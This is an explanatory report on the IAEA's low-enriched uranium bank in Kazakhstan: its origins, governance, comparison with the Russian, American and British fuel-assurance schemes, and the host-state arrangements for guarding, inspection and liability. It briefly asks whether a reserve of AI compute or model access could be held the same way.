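# The IAEA low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan, and whether a reserve of AI compute or model access could be held the same way

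## What the bank is and how it came to be built

The IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank is a stock of 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which manufacturers make into fuel for nuclear power stations. It is stored in Oskemen, a city in north-eastern Kazakhstan that many sources call Ust-Kamenogorsk, its Russian name. It belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body within the United Nations system that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort. A member state may buy from it when exceptional circumstances have cut off the supply to one of its power plants and the state cannot get uranium on the market or from anyone else.

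The stock is small. It would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common kind, or refuel it three times, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an article in the IAEA's magazine. That is enough to power a large city for about three years. The uranium sits in 60 steel cylinders of about 1.5 tonnes each, in a purpose-built store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. Ulba, a Kazakh company, runs the store for the IAEA. In January 2026 Galina Vologodskaya's *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, a Kazakh newspaper report, put the stock at less than a tenth of the nuclear material that Ulba once kept for its own production. No state had asked for any of the uranium when the operator gave its account in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

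The IAEA's Board of Governors, a "35-member policymaking body" (IAEA, 2009), set the rules for releasing the fuel. States rotate on and off the Board. The Director General, the agency's chief executive, applies the rules when a request comes in.

A buyer must also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The state keeps records of its nuclear material and declares them to the agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they find on site, and the agency concludes each year whether the state has diverted any declared material. If a state breaks its undertakings, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council. The bank requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. This excludes India, which has opened only some of its reactors to inspection (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*).

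### From mined uranium to reactor fuel

Uranium straight from the mine will not run most power reactors. Only about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Three industrial steps turn the mined material into fuel:

- Conversion. A chemical plant turns purified uranium into UF6, a solid at room temperature that becomes a gas on gentle heating.
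- Enrichment. A second plant takes the gas and raises the share of U-235, for most power reactors to somewhere below 5%.
- Fabrication. A third plant turns the enriched UF6 into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and seals the pellets in metal rods, which it bundles to fit a particular design of reactor.

Few countries do all three at home. Brazil used to ship its uranium to Canada for conversion and on to Britain for enrichment, then bring it back to make fuel. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, yet the Kazakh uranium now in the bank went to Russia for enrichment before it came back to be stored in Oskemen. Each leg gives another government a chance to stop the shipment.

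The bank stores its uranium as UF6, after enrichment and before fabrication. UF6 can go to any fabricator, whereas a finished fuel bundle fits only one type of reactor. Reactors differ in the enrichment they need, and Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank from 2003 to 2012, sketched a mix of three levels (4.95%, 3.20% and 1.60%) that would let one stock serve the widest range of designs. In storage, UF6 is a waxy, white-grey solid that does not deteriorate over many years. The buyer still needs someone to make the fuel, so 90 tonnes of UF6 would be little help to a state that had lost its fabricator along with its uranium supplier.

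Enrichment is the step that worries arms controllers. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and operators draw off the gas near the middle, which is richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many in a chain. If the operators feed the 5% product back through the machines, the share of U-235 keeps rising, with no physical limit at reactor grade.

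Most of the enrichment work is also done by then. An ideal plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium would keep all 7 of the U-235 atoms among them.

| Material | Share of U-235 | Atoms left, including the 7 of U-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| Fuel for most power reactors | about 5% | 140 |
| Upper limit of low-enriched uranium | 20% | 35 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 12 |
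| Typical weapons material | about 90% | 8 |

To reach 5% U-235, the plant must remove 860 unwanted atoms. To get from 5% to 90%, it must remove only 132 more. Real plants lose some U-235 in their waste, but a state that can fuel its own reactors has still done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to below 20% as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. The distinction became a practical matter for Kazakhstan in May 2026, after it signalled that it would take Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Tehran and Washington reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Iran held roughly 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. Specialists warned in Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* that the bank had no legal basis for receiving such material, and that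 Kazakhstan would need a separate legal framework, a separate building and new funding.

### Why a stock of fuel might discourage enrichment plants

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and many governments read that right as covering enrichment. Safeguards can show whether a state has diverted material from an enrichment plant, but not what a later government will do with the plant. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American charity that provided the bank's first funding, told Horner that a state may acquire the technology with no bad purpose and a later government may misuse or export it. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General of the IAEA until 2009, said in Arms Control Today's *Tackling the Nuclear Dilemma* that ready access to weapons-usable material puts a country "right on the edge" of being a nuclear-weapon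 state.

If inspectors cannot remove the danger, the remaining option is to give states less reason to build enrichment plants. Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chairman of NTI, made this case in 2006 in *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*. He argued that a country's choice between importing fuel and enriching its own "may pivot on one point": whether it can count on a supply that does not depend on politics. A state sure of its fuel could leave enrichment to others and save the cost of a plant.

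How well this works depends on why a state wants to enrich uranium. Iran argued at the time that foreign supply was too uncertain to rely on. Rolf Ekéus, then chairman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, answered in a statement that the IAEA published with Nunn's offer. He said that LEU was abundant on the world market and that a national plant would be "abnormally expensive" by comparison. If a state wants to enrich because it fears a cut-off, a reserve removes that fear. A government that wants prestige or the option of building a bomb will not change course because of a 90-tonne reserve, but it does lose its best public argument. According to Al Bayan, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, has defended the bank on the ground that such a government has to explain why it is paying for a plant it does not need.

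Many developing countries distrusted the idea. Some early proposals would have required a state to give up enrichment before it could draw on a reserve, which potential recipients saw as an attempt to take away a right the treaty gave them. Some IAEA members objected even to calling enrichment "sensitive". Nunn had spoken of a reserve for states with no enrichment plants of their own. The plan that reached the Board in November 2010 dropped these conditions, so a state could receive LEU and still build or expand a national fuel cycle.

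That concession probably made the bank possible, but it also changed what buyers agree to. Under the model supply agreement that Rauf describes, a buyer may not enrich the bank's uranium further without the IAEA's consent, but it does not have to promise not to enrich other uranium or build its own enrichment plant. The bank gives a state a reason to rely on the market but cannot require it to keep doing so.

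### From Eisenhower's proposal to a full store

The idea of a uranium bank is older than the IAEA. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that states give uranium from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful uses. He called the reserve a "bank". The IAEA was founded in 1957 with a statute that provided for such a reserve, but its members did not create one for more than half a century.

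ElBaradei took the matter up again in 2003. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, he raised the idea that countries should jointly control all production of weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium, as RFE/RL's *UN* (2003) reported. Rauf counts about 12 proposals over the next four years, from government guarantees of supply to international fuel-cycle centres. A stock of LEU was among the least demanding because no country with an enrichment plant had to share control of its plant. Rauf thinks such a stock is not enough and that lasting security requires multinational control of every enrichment plant, which is close to ElBaradei's 2003 idea.

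At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2006, Nunn, speaking for NTI, offered $50 million backed by the investor Warren Buffett for an LEU stock that the IAEA would own. The offer required the IAEA to approve the reserve and member states to add $100 million in cash or uranium. NTI left the location, structure and terms of access to the IAEA and its members. It set a two-year deadline, which it had to extend three times. Governments had pledged the $100 million by spring 2009, but the Board did not approve the bank until 3 December 2010.

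Twenty-eight states voted for the plan, none voted against, six abstained and Pakistan was absent. Opposition had softened since the previous year, when eight states voted against a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. Horner's account suggests several causes. The United States had lobbied hard, and some of the firmest opponents had rotated off the Board. Argentina and Brazil, which both have small enrichment facilities, moved only from opposition to abstention. American officials cared most about proliferation, while some other supporters saw the bank simply as insurance.

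Kazakhstan had shown interest in hosting the bank since 2009 and, according to the IAEA, made its formal offer on 29 July 2011. The two sides did not sign the host-state agreement, the treaty that governs the bank, until 27 August 2015. Rauf calls the negotiations "unduly protracted" and blames the IAEA's demands and the inexperience of both its staff and the Kazakh authorities.

Construction went faster. Ulba began the 880-square-metre steel building in September 2016, and the IAEA and Kazakhstan opened it on 29 August 2017, on schedule and on budget. The building would hold no fuel for another two years. At the opening, the IAEA (2017) said that the bank would exist only once the LEU had arrived. The agency had not yet invited bids from suppliers. Press coverage was less careful. *Nuclear Fuel Bank Established*, a short notice by Pitz in an arms-control magazine, treated the opening of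 the building as the establishment of the bank.

The first 32 cylinders, with 48 tonnes of LEU from the French company Orano, reached Oskemen on 17 October 2019 after more than four weeks of travel by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train. The IAEA (2019) declared the bank "established and operational" the same day. It finished receiving the other 28 cylinders, with 42 tonnes from Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom, on 10 December, according to its photo essay *The Journeys of the Two Shipments of Low-Enriched Uranium* (2020).

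The IAEA had hoped to have the bank working by the end of 2014. More than thirteen years passed between Buffett's pledge and the arrival of the last cylinder, and construction took about one of them. Winning the vote, agreeing terms with the host, arranging transit through Russia and China, and buying the uranium took most of the rest. Anyone planning a similar reserve should expect building the storehouse to be easier than these other steps.

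States that rely on foreign suppliers for AI might want a reserve, either of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and time on them) or of access to the models. An international body could own the reserve, but the machines would still have to be on some state's territory. Could this arrangement assure supply while preventing the host from seizing the reserve?

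## Choosing who owns the reserve, who hosts it and who may release it

A state that fears losing its fuel supply can protect itself in several ways, and drawing on a warehouse of uranium comes last. In June 2007 ElBaradei gave the Board a report that arranged the options in three levels. Britain restated them four years later in a proposal that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011):

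- The market. Power companies buy from commercial suppliers, as they do now.
- Backup commitments. Companies that enrich uranium promise to fill the gap if politics interrupts a buyer's deliveries, and their governments promise in advance to allow the exports.
- A reserve. The IAEA controls a stock of LEU in one or more places. Alternatively, governments keep the LEU and promise to hand it over when the IAEA asks, which makes the reserve a "virtual" one.

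*Security of Fuel Supply* (2012), a set of lecture slides by Kevin Alldred, who managed the bank project at the IAEA, shows how one level of assurance could follow another. If a state lost its supply, the Director General would check whether it met the agreed criteria. If it did, the remaining enrichment companies would cover the lost contract in equal shares. The IAEA would turn to a reserve only if one of those companies or governments broke its commitment. A physical stock therefore protects buyers against broken promises, and it is more valuable when fewer further promises must be kept before the fuel is delivered.

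### Four schemes, and who can still refuse

Between November 2009 and March 2011 the Board approved three schemes: Russia's reserve at Angarsk, the bank, and a British system of guarantees. The United States opened its own reserve in August 2011.

| | IAEA bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British Nuclear Fuel Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes | None |
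| Owner | IAEA | Russia, until it delivers the fuel to the IAEA | United States | The supplier, under an ordinary contract |
| Host | Kazakhstan | Russia | United States | None |
| Who releases the fuel | Director General | Director General; Russia then licenses the export and delivers | Energy Department; the State Department must agree to foreign use | Supplier state, once the Director General confirms that the buyer qualifies |
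| Main conditions | Comprehensive safeguards, with no open case before the Board | The same, for states without nuclear weapons | "Good nonproliferation credentials" and an American intermediary | Non-Proliferation Treaty membership, comprehensive safeguards, no open case before the Board |
| Payment | Full replacement cost, in advance | Market price, which pays for refilling the reserve | Market price, which goes to the US Treasury | The contract price |
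| Latest known status | Full since December 2019 | Full since November 2010; on the IAEA's list of schemes in 2015 | Application form valid until August 2027 | Approved in March 2011; on the IAEA's list of schemes in 2015 |

Under the British scheme, the supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary supply contract. The supplier's government promises not to revoke the export licence as long as the Director General can confirm the buyer's good standing. The scheme costs almost nothing because it holds no uranium. It is narrower than the backup commitments in ElBaradei's report, since no second company takes over the supply.

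That promise has two exceptions, one for the supplier state's international obligations and one for its published export licensing standards. The standards include domestic law, which a parliament can change. If the supplier state suspends the licence under either exception, it can also ask for the fuel back. An agreement lasts at most three years, so it covers only a small part of the decades a reactor runs.

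Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality* that no court could penalise a supplier state for breaking its guarantee. He thinks the guarantee would still help, because a government that refuses to supply a buyer the IAEA has certified as in good standing will look politically motivated. This makes refusal more embarrassing, but it doesn't get the buyer any fuel if the supplier refuses anyway.

The American reserve is the largest of the three stocks, and its owner kept the most control. In 2005 the US energy secretary set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium to be diluted into about 290 tonnes of LEU, some of which would pay for the work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011) sets out the terms of sale. A foreign power company must buy through an American supplier, which needs an export licence. The State Department has to agree, and the Energy Department,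 which consults the Commerce and Defense departments, may rank requests and consider other government interests. A country that has lost a Russian or European supplier might get help on these terms, but one in a dispute with Washington would need Washington's approval.

The American stock also shows that an owner can change a reserve's purpose. The 2005 offer was for foreign buyers only. When Congress gave $49.5 million to the IAEA's bank in the 2008 budget, it reasoned that the bank had freed up the American uranium and recommended opening it to American buyers too. Power plants in the United States can now apply for the same 230 tonnes. The notice does not provide for refilling the reserve after a sale. The scheme is still open, and the application form for the U.S. Department of Energy's *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program* is valid until 31 August 2027.

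Russia gave up more control at Angarsk. The Director General decides on a release without going back to the Board or to Moscow. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear analyst, explains in a chapter of Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) that the Board was left out because it might include governments that had cut the buyer off, and they could try to block the release. Once the Director General notifies Russia, it must issue the licences and carry the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership and passes it to the buyer almost at once. The IAEA insisted on the port as the handover point so that it would not be liable for an accident on the way there.

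Until that handover, Russia owns the uranium, stores it on Russian soil and controls its transport to the port. Russia could therefore withhold the fuel even if, as its ambassador to the IAEA said, no one could interfere with the Director General's decision (Harvey, *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*). In October 2010, Ukraine, which then had 15 reactors, acquired a tenth of the enrichment centre that stores the reserve. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a Ukrainian request for fuel would depend on Russian export licences and transport.

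National ownership made the Angarsk reserve quick and cheap to set up, because Russia already had the uranium and the site. Russia proposed the reserve in June 2007 and finished filling it in November 2010, about a quarter of the time the bank took. According to Khlopkov's chapter in Yudin, the storage facility cost about $1 million and its upkeep costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Russia also supplied the uranium, which was worth roughly $250 million according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*.

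The bank divides the roles that Russia and the United States each combine in their own reserves. The IAEA owns the fuel, so no single government can refuse to sell it. The suppliers have already delivered the uranium, so they cannot stop a later release unless they kept consent rights over it. Kazakhstan, as the host, could still block the IAEA's access to the fuel, and the host-state agreement is the protection against that.

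Other designs would have reduced the dependence on a host. ElBaradei's three-level framework allowed the stock to be held in several places, so that no one government could block all of it. In 2008 Germany went further and proposed an international enrichment plant on land over which a state would cede sovereign and administrative rights to the IAEA. The agency would license and inspect the plant and control its exports. Harvey considered this a distant prospect because it would give the agency a large new job. Even if a state ceded the land, trucks and trains would still have to cross the surrounding territory that it controlled.

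None of the four schemes covers fuel fabrication. Britain suggested that its guarantee might later extend to fabricators. Japan had proposed in 2006 that states register their spare capacity at every step from mining to finished fuel, so that the IAEA could match it with buyers who had trouble getting supplies.

### The dispute over the right to enrich

Like the bank, the Angarsk reserve and the British scheme leave a buyer free to build its own enrichment plant. But Russia's first draft for the Angarsk enrichment centre, a separate project from the reserve, would have admitted only countries without enrichment plants. Negotiators removed the condition shortly before the signing in May 2007, because many states had told the IAEA that they would not give up the right to enrich. Khlopkov's chapter in Yudin lists Argentina, Australia, Canada, South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan among these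 states. Kazakhstan co-founded the centre and later became the host of the bank.

Developing countries made the objection most forcefully. They suspected a cartel of suppliers and saw a new form of discrimination. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already divides its members into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not, and a second division, between states that enrich uranium and states that buy it from them, would put most developing countries on the weaker side of both.

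In May 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mainly African, Asian and Latin American states, rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the grounds of its "alleged 'sensitivity'", as Harvey records. A month later developing countries on the Board stalled the talks when ElBaradei asked to present a detailed plan for a fuel bank by September. They said they would not support anything that might endanger their right to a national fuel cycle. India reportedly led the resistance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009), although it had never joined the treaty that grants the right.

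The Board answered in the resolutions that created the reserves. When it approved the Angarsk reserve in November 2009, by 23 votes to 8 with 3 abstentions, it stated that the reserve was only a backup to the market and would not affect the treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. When it approved the bank a year later, it went further and said that member states' rights, including the right to set up or expand their own fuel production, were to "remain intact", in the words of Alldred's slides.

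The Non-Aligned Movement was still not satisfied. At the treaty's review conference in May 2010, between the two votes, it called any decision premature and warned against using non-proliferation as a pretext for withholding technology. Its members held 14 of the Board's 35 seats when Harvey counted them in 2011. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority, so that was too few to defeat a proposal but enough to influence its terms.

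One example is the requirement that buyers have an Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access than a comprehensive safeguards agreement does. Britain's original proposal included this requirement, but the version the Board approved did not, and neither reserve has it. Harvey thinks this suited the sponsors too, because having fewer conditions opens the scheme to more of the states that might otherwise build enrichment plants.

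The Board's answer is legally sound. A state does not have to give up any right in order to qualify, and the legal position of a state that never uses the bank is unchanged. But the objectors were worried about what might follow. Harvey writes that they "are not mistaken" about the sponsors, who mainly want fewer enrichment plants under national control and hope to achieve through incentives what they could not get by treaty. Moniz counts it as a benefit that the bank makes governments justify a national plant, but a government that wants one would see this as pressure. The Board could promise that the bank would not require states to give up their rights, but not that other governments would never cite the bank when arguing about a state's centrifuges.

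Anyone designing a similar reserve will probably face the same objection from states that expect to remain buyers. The IAEA dealt with this objection by asking only for commitments that nearly all of those states had already made.

### How Kazakhstan became the host

The Board approved the bank in December 2010 without knowing where it would be, as Kyodo News reported in *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010). It asked the Director General to consider offers from any member state, and its plan allowed more than one host.

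The IAEA issued its call for a host on 27 May 2011. Lewis (2011), in *Who Will Host the Fuel Bank?*, reduced the requirements to two: at least one industrial-scale plant that handled UF6, and membership of the relevant agreements on nuclear safety and security. He listed 23 states with a safeguarded conversion, enrichment or fabrication plant and checked each state's membership of four of those agreements. Only Chile, Germany and Kazakhstan belonged to all four, but Chile's facilities were not really industrial-scale and Germany was losing interest in nuclear power. This was a blogger's rough test, done for fun, but the outcome matched it. Kazakhstan applied on 29 July with two possible sites, Ulba and the town of Kurchatov, and by March 2012 it was the only candidate, according to Kazinform's *Kazakh President opens IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank*.

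Ulba was a practical host because it was a licensed nuclear site that already stored, moved and processed LEU on a commercial scale. Vladimir Shkolnik, then head of Kazatomprom, claimed that the plant had operated for more than four decades without a nuclear leak or accident, as The Astana Times reported in *Talks over IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank in Kazakhstan Near Completion*. He was promoting the bid, so the claim needs some caution. He also argued that the bank, then planned at 60 to 70 tonnes, would add only 5–7% to the uranium already at the plant, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan decides on site for nuclear fuel bank*. An increase of that size would add little hazard for the people of Oskemen.

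Kazakhstan's political record also mattered. It had accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows more inspection than the bank's buyers must accept. It had no enrichment plant on its territory when it co-founded the Angarsk centre in 2007, so a Kazakh government that seized the bank's fuel would have no plant at home to enrich it further. Angarsk, in Russia, is next to a large enrichment complex, but Russia already has nuclear weapons and would gain little from the fuel.

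After independence, Kazakhstan had also given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil. In 1994 it let the United States fly about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Ulba itself, in Project Sapphire. A government that gave up bomb material is unlikely to steal reactor fuel. But a later government may have other plans. Hinderstein gave that warning about enrichment plants, and it also applies to countries that host a reserve.

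Location was the weak point of the bid. Harvey notes that the IAEA's staff had said they would prefer a host with easy access to international transport. Kazakhstan has no coast on the open sea, and the nearest port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail. No coastal state applied, so the IAEA could not weigh a port against Ulba's experience. It had to seek transit agreements from Russia and China, which gave two more governments a say in whether the fuel could move.

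Kazakhstan was the only candidate, so the IAEA had to reach terms with it or have no bank. Kazakhstan also knew that the IAEA already had the donors' money, a Board decision and a target date. A host in that position might have asked for a great deal, but Kazakhstan leases the store to the IAEA for one euro a year, so it apparently did not ask for money. It wanted the bank too. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, had suggested hosting one, according to AsiaNews (2015).

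Neither side could replace the other, and the talks dragged on. Dalton reported in *IAEA and Kazakhstan in discussions on LEU bank* (2013) that by June 2013 the IAEA had sent 12 technical missions and was still studying the earthquake risk at a possible site. The two sides settled the text only in January 2015. The causes Rauf gives for the delay suggest that a second candidate host would not have prevented it, but it would have given the IAEA an alternative when the talks slowed.

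A host's bargaining position also improves once the fuel has arrived. To leave Kazakhstan, the IAEA would need another state with a suitable plant, a second host-state agreement, a new building and permission to move 60 cylinders of UF6 across Russia or China. The owner is therefore better off finding an alternative host before the first delivery, when it can still easily pursue an offer from a second country. Splitting the stock between two hosts would give more lasting protection, but the owner would have to pay for two stores and two sets of guards.

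## Guarding and inspecting the fuel on the host's site

The IAEA owns the uranium in Oskemen but has no guards there. Kazakh police protect the store, a Kazakh regulator licenses the plant, and Ulba's staff handle the cylinders. The host-state agreement gives the IAEA legal possession and control of the fuel, but the same article applies Kazakh law to the fuel except where the agreement provides otherwise.

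The IAEA had little alternative to this arrangement, because it employs inspectors but no police, and governments expect each state to protect the nuclear material on its territory. An amendment to the main treaty on the subject, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, extended that duty from international shipments to material in domestic storage. The amendment took effect for Kazakhstan on 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's list of the country's treaties.

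Ulba joined the state company Kazatomprom in 1997, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *History JSC UMP*. The company that handles the fuel, the regulator that inspects it and the police who guard it therefore all answer to one government. They may catch each other's mistakes, but none of them is independent of the government, so the IAEA needs its own way to see what happens in the store in case the government decides to interfere.

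### What Kazakhstan must provide

Kazakhstan provides the storage facility for the IAEA's exclusive use, and neither side may use it for anything except the bank. The treaty defines the bank as at most 60 full cylinders of uranium enriched to no more than 4.95%, so it could not hold Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

The work includes receiving, moving, weighing and sampling the cylinders, keeping accounts of the uranium and preparing it for shipment. Ulba has "prime responsibility" for safety and security, in Jawerth's words. Kazakhstan must make sure that a licensed operator with qualified staff and working equipment is always available, and that Ulba's duties are still carried out if it closes or cannot do the work. The government also needs the IAEA's agreement before any change to Ulba's organisation or resources that could affect the bank, such as moving experienced staff elsewhere.

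Two further agreements cover the practical details, one between the IAEA and the energy ministry and one on Ulba's services. A Joint Coordinating Committee has overseen the work since September 2015. Its members come from the IAEA, the nuclear regulator, the foreign ministry, Kazatomprom and Ulba, according to The Astana Times' *Ulba Metallurgical Plant Leads in World Uranium Production*. The IAEA can raise problems in the committee before they become diplomatic disputes.

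The IAEA's safety standards are normally advice to governments, but the treaty requires Kazakhstan to apply them to the bank through its own law. Kazakhstan must follow the basic safety and security documents, but it may replace the more detailed guides with equivalent measures. Its regulator enforces the rules. Kazakhstan must immediately tell the IAEA about any change in the law or in Ulba's licence that could affect the bank.

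Kazakh authorities must also keep intruders out of the store, prevent disturbances nearby and post whatever police or other guards this requires. They must send enough officers to keep order at the boundary if the Director General asks for them. The treaty does not provide for the IAEA to bring its own guards.

### Who may enter

IAEA staff may enter the store, and any part of the plant they need for the bank's work, at any time and without hindrance. United Nations officials with business at the bank and outside experts on IAEA missions have the same right. All must follow the site's safety and security rules, and Kazakhstan may escort them.

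The visits are unlikely to be a surprise, because the IAEA notifies Kazakhstan before its people arrive and many of them need visas. Kazakhstan must issue these free of charge and as quickly as possible, and it may not refuse people entry or expel them because of their official work. Visas can allow repeated visits for a year or more. The IAEA may also keep an office and a representative in Kazakhstan, and someone already in the country could reach Oskemen much sooner than a team from Vienna.

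Anyone else needs the Director General's consent to reach the fuel, with three exceptions:

- Kazakh regulators may enter to carry out their inspections.
- Ulba's staff may enter to do the work in their contract with the IAEA.
- Kazakh authorities may enter to deal with an emergency or danger, or the threat of one, that requires urgent action.

Rauf describes emergencies as the only case in which Ulba's technical staff can enter without advance permission. But the treaty also makes exceptions for inspections and contract work, both in the text Kazakhstan ratified (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic*, 2016) and in the French version (IAEA, *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement*, 2017).

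Under the actual rules, an Ulba employee may be in the store on an ordinary day to weigh a cylinder or check a valve. Their presence alone is therefore not a sign of trouble, though it would be if Rauf's account were complete. The IAEA has to find out what people did inside, which is harder than finding out that they went in.

Ulba must record every entry to the fuel under these exceptions and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible. It must also keep a log of entries to the building and of the work done there, and hand it over promptly when the IAEA asks. The treaty sets no deadline in hours or days for either. It does not define an emergency, so Kazakh officials would decide whether there is one, and the IAEA could challenge their decision only afterwards.

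Ulba keeps the log and also employs the people who enter most often. The log is useful for routine supervision, but an employee who wanted to hide a visit would not record it, so the IAEA needs evidence that Ulba does not control.

### Seals, instruments and separate accounts

The IAEA may put its own locks and seals on its property. A lock delays an intruder. A seal is a much weaker barrier, but no one can open and reclose a well-designed seal without leaving a trace. An inspector who finds the right seal intact on a cylinder valve has evidence that no one has opened the valve since the last check.

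The IAEA may also install monitoring equipment to confirm that the store is protected at all times against natural hazards, illegal removal, damage, sabotage and forcible seizure. Kazakhstan must help install, run and maintain the equipment. Under the treaty, installing it does not make the IAEA responsible for security, so if a camera showed a gap in the fence, Kazakhstan would still have to close it.

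How quickly the equipment could raise an alarm depends on whether it transmits data or only records it. The treaty requires Kazakhstan to provide a reliable telephone line, high-speed internet and unhindered access to a satellite channel. The IAEA may send messages in code, and Kazakhstan may not intercept them. Live monitoring from Vienna is therefore legally possible, although the treaty does not require it. Kazakhstan would still supply the electricity and the internet connection. If either is at risk, it must give the IAEA's needs the same priority as those of its most important government bodies. If the signal were lost, the IAEA would know that something was wrong, but it could not tell from that alone whether the cause was a power cut or a takeover.

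Under safeguards, Kazakhstan must also treat the store as a separate facility, with its own uranium accounts. Ulba works with the same kind of material next door. It has made fuel pellets from UF6 since the 1970s, and in 2023 it produced test pellets with enrichments from 3% to 4.95%, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's history. If the bank and the workshops shared one set of accounts, someone could use the bank's uranium to cover a shortage in production. With separate accounts, any uranium that moves between them must be recorded in both.

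The store is also much easier to inspect than the workshops. In a fuel plant, uranium is spread through pipes, powder, scrap and waste, and inspectors have to estimate some of it. In the store, they can count 60 cylinders, check their numbers and seals, and weigh or sample any that look suspicious. The IAEA's *Safety security and safeguards* notes that all nuclear material in Kazakhstan is under safeguards, so a cylinder moved next door would still be somewhere inspectors visit.

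### Who pays after an accident

The most immediate danger from UF6 is chemical. If it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. Ulba has experience with this hazard because it has made hydrofluoric acid, a solution of hydrogen fluoride in water, since 1951.

Nuclear liability treaties generally make a plant's operator, rather than anyone else, pay for nuclear damage, even if the operator was not at fault. Kazakhstan joined one of these treaties, the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, on 29 March 2011. The host-state agreement applies the updated version of that convention to the store, with Ulba as the liable operator and Kazakhstan as the responsible state. People near the plant who suffered nuclear damage would claim against Ulba, even though the IAEA owns the fuel. Kazakhstan would have to keep applying the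 updated convention to the bank even if it withdrew from that convention.

For other kinds of damage, Kazakhstan and the IAEA each pay for what their own people cause. Kazakhstan is also responsible for Ulba and must defend the IAEA, at Kazakhstan's expense, against claims that arise from Ulba's mistakes. The amount of insurance does not limit this duty.

Rauf warned that the IAEA could not adequately cover the risks of handling and moving the fuel, so the agency probably could not have accepted ownership on much worse terms. The arrangement also makes sense for safety, because the people who handle the cylinders can do the most to prevent an accident. An owner that ran the store with its own staff would gain independence from the host but would have to take on more of this liability.

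### Keeping the fuel ready to ship

The treaty did not allow fuel into the store until the IAEA was satisfied with the arrangements. The agency's experts visited in March 2016 and found that the store's design met its safety and security guidance, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel 'bank' on target for September 2017 launch*. Kazinform's *LEU storage at Ulba Metallurgical Plant to be built in May 2017* (2016) reported that the agency planned a further review in September 2017 to decide finally whether the store was ready. As the fuel's owner, the IAEA had most control over standards before delivery, because it could still keep its uranium elsewhere.

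Kazakhstan also had to have emergency plans before the bank began work. The plans must cover transport and accidents inside and outside the plant, and Kazakhstan must review them periodically. Ulba must immediately tell the Kazakh authorities and the IAEA about any incident at the bank, and about trouble elsewhere on the site that could endanger it. Local people worried about earthquakes, but Terry Wood, who ran the project for the IAEA, told Kazakh journalists in June 2015 that the store would be safe from them, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Assures Kazakh Public Uranium Bank Will Be Safe, Secure Facility*. He also pointed out that the nuclear industry moves hundreds of these cylinders every week.

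Although the uranium does not deteriorate in storage, the IAEA has to recertify all 60 cylinders at set intervals to show that they still meet the international standard for transporting UF6. Without valid certificates, the fuel could not leave Kazakhstan even if it were safe in storage at Oskemen, so the bank could not supply a buyer who needed it.

Recertification was an unusual problem because the cylinders were full. In ordinary trade, a fuel factory empties a cylinder, and the cylinder's owner can test it before refilling it. The bank's cylinders may stay full for decades. The bank recertified them in 2023 and 2024, four to five years after they arrived, and Ulba claims that no one had done this with filled cylinders before. Ulba's engineering subsidiary made special equipment and developed a method for checking the valves. Any long-term reserve is likely to involve some task like this,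 which ordinary trade never requires because its stock keeps moving.

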